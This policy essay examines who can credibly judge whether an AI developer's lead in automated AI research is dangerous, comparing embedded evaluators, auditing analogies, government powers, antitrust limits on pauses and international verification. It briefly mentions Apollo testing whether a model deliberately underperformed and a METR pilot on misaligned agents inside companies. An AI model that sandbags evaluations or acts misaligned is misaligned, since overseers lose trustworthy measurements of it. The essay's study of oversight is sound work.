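OpenAI has used outside evaluators for years, but not equally for every danger. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found that the system card for GPT-5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, listed an external evaluator for every category tracked under OpenAI's safety framework except self-improvement. SecureBio and a US government institute evaluated biological risks. The security firm Irregular and the American and British AI institutes tested hacking ability. Apollo also checked whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests.

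The later cards leave the decision with OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement. METR evaluated the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. METR specialises in measuring how well models complete long technical tasks, so its work is relevant to self-improvement, but OpenAI's own committee still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below High on its debugging test, and its summary of that model's safety names no outside evaluator of self-improvement.

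The omission is partly understandable. A biologist can test whether a public model gives dangerous advice, but OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement concern the productivity of its own researchers. To assess that, an evaluator would need internal data, which OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to share. But self-improvement is also the category that outsiders have the fewest other ways to check.

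None of the current arrangements gives a judge everything needed to rule on a lead:

| Arrangement | Unreleased models | Research speed | Rivals | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment at Anthropic, August to October | Test scores, but not the models | Extensive internal data | Test scores of their models | Conclusions, without most of the key evidence | None promised |
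| METR's team at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and systems | Access close to that of Anthropic's risk team | No arrangement announced | No veto, but some redactions | None promised |
| Compulsory review of an Anthropic Risk Report | As described in the report | As described in the report | As described in the report | Everything except confidential details | None, and executives decide first |
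| OpenAI's first embedded assessments, from November | Selected models and versions | Not a stated aim | No arrangement announced | Some redactions | None announced |

### Enron and the credit rating agencies

Karpf expects embedded evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Many Andersen staff had desks at Enron's headquarters, and Enron hired some of them. When Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron had hidden enormous debts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001.

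Karpf concludes that monitoring fails without government enforcement. Enron doesn't fit this conclusion well, because the law already required the audit and regulators could already punish fraud. The problem was that Enron chose and paid its auditor. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although after Enron collapsed Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, created a body to inspect auditors, and made some auditors wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client.

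METR doesn't have Andersen's financial motive, since Anthropic doesn't pay it, but it does depend on developers for access to their models. An evaluator that exists to study frontier models can do little without that access, so it may want to please the developers.

Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, offer a cleaner test of how payment affects an evaluator's judgment. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In a 2012 study in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than those of Standard & Poor's. Once both charged issuers, Standard & Poor's ratings rose and the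 difference disappeared.

The 2008 financial crisis showed how much such a bias could matter. The official US inquiry found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated that highly that year. Payment by issuers was one cause. Another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could also have made.

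Competition from an independent judge seems to improve other judges' work. Han Xia reported in the same journal in 2014 that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating it too. A second evaluator that did not depend on an AI developer could similarly improve the first evaluator's work, even if it had no power over the developer.

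### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix conflicts of interest in auditing comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, where plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. Normally each plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system over two years and published the results in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013.

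They took 473 plants and randomly selected 233 for the new system, leaving the other 240 to hire auditors as usual. For the selected plants, they changed four things:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent independent technicians to measure pollution again at a random sample of plants.
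4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the technicians'.

The technicians also visited plants under the old system, so the researchers could check the auditors' reports. Ordinary auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

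Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new system, so better auditors can't explain the result.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk because the regulator concentrated its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, on extreme violations. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

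The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also depended on a regulator that could act on the reports. If the regulator had ignored them, the auditors might have become more honest without the air becoming any cleaner.

### How to audit a lead

Second checks and penalties deter a false report only if the penalty is at least the auditor's gain divided by the chance of being caught. If pleasing a developer is worth $5 million in future work and a second check catches one false report in five, the penalty has to be at least $25 million, which could ruin a small evaluator. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, allows a much smaller penalty because it brings the gain close to zero.

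So far each developer has chosen its own evaluators. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with outside auditors or evaluators, but that pledge alone still lets them choose which ones. Developers could instead pay into a common pool run by a body that assigned the evaluators. Twenty evaluators at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million a year, about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Such a pool would answer much of Karpf's objection about pay. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations can do the work and each has its own speciality, but a body independent of the developers could at least make the choice.

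Repeating a measurement is also harder for AI research than for smoke. Two honest teams given Anthropic's data could report accelerations of 1.1 and 2.9, whereas two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings from one chimney. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, since developers don't yet make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. To judge a lead this way, the developer and the judge would have to agree on the measure, the baseline period and the method of analysis before either saw the results.

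An outside evaluator could measure a developer's lead in months without learning how any company's models work. It could keep a private set of research tasks and test each developer's best internal model on them every month. If company A's model reaches a certain score in March and company B's reaches it in June, A was three months ahead at that level. If B instead hasn't reached it by September, A's lead is at least six months. The evaluator could publish only a range, such as "three to six months", which would reveal no trade secrets.

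This method gives only a minimum time until a rival catches up, and a developer could hold back its best model or train it on similar tasks. The published range might also alarm a foreign government. But the access it requires is not unrealistic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part over the same month. The pilot examined misaligned agents inside the companies, not how far apart the companies were, but it shows that four competitors will give the same evaluator access.

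An evaluator that knew several companies' secrets would be an attractive target for spies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what they share, and an evaluator with more access would need security closer to the developers' own.

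The verdict would also have to change what the company does. A developer could agree by contract to a waiting period that starts if the judge finds a dangerous lead or if the developer withholds important evidence from the judge. Under such a contract, Anthropic could still have dropped the check of its computing power, but doing so would have delayed its research.

The contract would also have to settle who bears the burden of proof. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes Anthropic's twofold threshold. With that evidence, the company could continue if the judge had to show that progress had doubled, but would have to wait if the company itself had to show that progress had not doubled. The parties would have to choose the rule before the estimate arrived, because afterwards the company would know which rule let it continue.

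## Governments as judges

Unlike METR and the other outside evaluators, a government can impose consequences on a developer that never agreed to them. But that power removes the conflict of interest only if officials decide for themselves whether the lead is dangerous and have no stake in the answer.

### Who makes the finding under existing laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei's 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes both as transparency laws. The EU's AI Act gives officials more power. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they comply with the Act.

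| Law | Who judges the risk | Can the state overrule the finding? | Maximum cost of a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | The developer | No, but the attorney general can sue over false statements | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | No, but the attorney general can sue over false statements | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
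| EU: AI Act and code of practice | The developer, normally with outside evaluators | Yes, the European Commission can test a model and have it withdrawn from the European market | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. SB 53 also excuses a false statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. That is fair to people working on an uncertain science, but the experiments on biased judgement suggest that developers' mistakes are most likely to be sincere.

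A European fine could be far larger. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. That is less than the roughly $2 billion a six-week delay might cost, though losing the European market would cost much more. But the Commission has to learn of a problem before it can act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty to report incidents depends on the uncertain scope of one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

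### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had still not published the framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which models it covered, or whether developers could also share them with other governments.

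Anthropic gave the government a preview before releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) recounts that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time.

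Officials had spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report based on anonymous officials (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the White House, reportedly in response to a request for feedback, that users could get round the model's guardrails. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and develops its own models, so it had several interests in the outcome.

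Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that could help foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and users regained access from 1 July.

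The government overruled a developer's judgement within three days of a release, and the company obeyed. This was a much stronger check than a $1 million fine. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its own next model only to a small group of partners. A government that believes a model is dangerous can't always wait for a long inquiry.

But the Commerce Department showed the public no evidence, so nobody outside could judge whether the finding was right. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the department published no criteria and used its power selectively against a company already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. METR had months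 of evidence but, unlike the department, no power to act on it.

The order was also about guardrails and foreign access, not the size of Anthropic's lead. It may have slowed the company's research as a side effect, because it covered foreign staff.

### The White House Accord

The administration returned to voluntary promises on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only a start.

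The accord's first deadlines fall in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

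These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and no official has to accept or reject what they find. A company with a lenient auditor and low standards could meet every deadline.

### Can an official rule that a lead is dangerous?

None of these measures allows an official to rule that a company's lead is dangerous when its model is not dangerous. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a model. The executive order deals with access to models, export controls with who may use them, and the accord with their safety.

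The EU comes closest to judging whether a developer's lead is dangerous. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", and the code of practice lists automated AI research among the abilities that developers should consider. But the Commission would be judging only models offered in Europe, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research might stay outside the Commission's reach while its lead grew.

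Competition law already lets officials act against dominant companies, but only over how those companies gained or used their market power. Under a 1966 US Supreme Court ruling, a monopoly that results from a superior product is lawful. A developer that pulled far ahead through better research would therefore not have broken competition law by doing so.

### Why rivals can't easily agree to slow down

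Competition law also makes it risky for developers to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

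Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that competing on price would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused.

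A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses, would be easier to defend than a formal pact. But the firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause work also help to prove that the companies have an agreement. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires every developer to stop at a specified threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

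Courts distrust agreements between competitors because these agreements tend to benefit the companies that make them, and the leader may benefit most. Suppose Anthropic is three months of progress ahead of OpenAI and both agree to halve their pace. OpenAI now needs six months to reach Anthropic's present position, so Anthropic has the best product for twice as long. If both stop completely, Anthropic keeps its lead for as long as the freeze lasts.

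In September Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant that no company would fall behind by being careful, which is the usual reason for coordinating. But the leader's commercial advantage is also one reason to doubt its judgement.

Other agreements would shrink the lead. If every developer had to stop at the same level of capability, rivals could catch up while the leader waited. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed similar shared limits that would rise as developers proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that they named no government role or means of enforcement. Without a law supporting it, a binding version of their plan could face the same legal objection.

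### Amodei's five principles

In his own essay that day, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
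3. All frontier developers would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
5. A qualified agency could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train. They would take the final decision away from the company. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and his earlier essay also called for protection against political favouritism. Congress would have to pass a law to put the principles into effect, and the President would have to sign it. That looks unlikely while the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports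 in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Even this law might not let an official call a lead dangerous. The fifth principle compares a model's capabilities with its safety and security, so a company that was far ahead could pass if its model was obedient and well guarded. The company would still be subject to the waiting period.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

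The AI Futures Project supports the first three principles and likes the idea of a waiting period. Lifland expects disputes over blocking models because no one can assess the risks well, but he would still rather give the government that power than trust companies to weigh the public interest against their own. The group would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. That would require officials to monitor computers, whereas the fifth principle would require them to judge how capable and safe a model is.

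Lifland's larger objection is that a domestic slowdown is not enough. The group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait for every improved model from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

Arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *v* of China's pace. Its lead shrinks by 1 − *v* months every month, so China draws level after *L*/(1 − *v*) months. At China's pace, the United States would have made the same progress in *vL*/(1 − *v*) months. The slowdown therefore gains exactly *L* months, and a different pace would change how long it lasted but not the time gained. With a nine-month lead, for example, the United States could go at half China's pace for 18 months and gain nine months.

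According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chips and export controls. If such controls slowed China, the same lead would give the United States more time, but probably not the many years that the AI Futures Project wants. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

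### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Amodei's model for a testing agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new plane, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this approval work for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017.

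The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the plane's horizontal tail about four times as far. Important FAA officials didn't know about the change or understand what it meant.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result and did not tell the agency. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights that then crashed, killing 346 people.

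The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval throughout, but it depended on Boeing to know what needed checking. The employees who could have told the FAA worked for Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced potential undue pressure.

Delegation can work. American airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the crashes, and in 2020 Congress tightened the system without abolishing it. But the FAA had its own engineers and decades of accident data. An AI agency would start with much less, and the best evidence about a developer's research speed would be inside the company. Embedded evaluators would help only if the agency could understand and challenge what they reported.

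### The government's own interest in a lead

How quickly governments grounded the 737 MAX also matched their interests. China, which was developing a competing jet, grounded the plane the day after the second crash. The United States did so two days later, after most other major aviation authorities had acted. A government that wants its country's manufacturer to succeed has a reason to demand more proof, but the timing doesn't prove that either country acted out of self-interest. Chinese citizens had died in the crash, and the FAA said it was waiting for evidence linking the two accidents.

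The same is true of AI. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* is titled *Winning the Race*, and Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. An official who declared an American company's lead dangerous would be calling the policy's success a threat. The finding could also alarm China and lead to demands that the United States give up its advantage.

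A government still has a better incentive than a company, because its citizens would bear much more of the loss. In the earlier example, a delay was worthwhile for society if the chance of catastrophe was above 0.1%, but for the company only if it was above 10%. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its government counted a quarter of the loss and the same $2 billion cost of delay, its threshold would be 0.4%. If it also thought a delay would cost the country $18 billion in strategic advantage, its threshold would rise to 4%, which is lower than the company's but still 40 times society's.

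A government can also be too eager to find danger. Officials who dislike a company may call its lead dangerous for political reasons. R Street's complaint about the June withdrawal shows how hard it is to dispel that suspicion when officials publish no criteria. Officials may also want the lead for themselves. A state that took control of a company's best model in the name of safety could add it to the army and police force it already has. Amodei worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of such AI, and wants checks on both.

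Published criteria, a right of appeal and officials a president can't easily dismiss would reduce these dangers. Foreign regulators could provide another check. The EU has no developer in the leading group, so it has less reason to protect an American lead, but it might be too ready to restrict a foreign competitor.

### International judges and the problem of verification

An international body could balance the interests of countries that are ahead against those of countries that are behind. China would have good reason to point out a dangerous American lead, and the United States to challenge an exaggerated claim. So far the two governments have agreed on much less. Amodei mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not give anyone authority to judge a lead.

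Anthropic, as quoted by Felstead, says a credible pause requires well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others have stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Each government would have to let inspectors near some of its most valuable secrets, and the leading country would have to give up some of its advantage.

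Arms control has a mixed record on verification. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. Large training runs are somewhat like missiles in that they are hard to hide, because they need big data centres that use a lot of power. Research on better algorithms is more like biological weapons work, since a small team can make important progress out of sight and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or running experiments.

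Inspections would also have to become more frequent as AI sped up research. Suppose inspectors visit every three months, and a country that cheats can do research at five times the agreed pace. Between visits, it could make 15 months of permitted progress, which would put it a year ahead of the countries that complied. At twice the agreed pace, it would be only three months ahead. An agreement would be easier to enforce if governments reached it before AI had made research several times faster, but they might not yet have the evidence to persuade them that they needed one.
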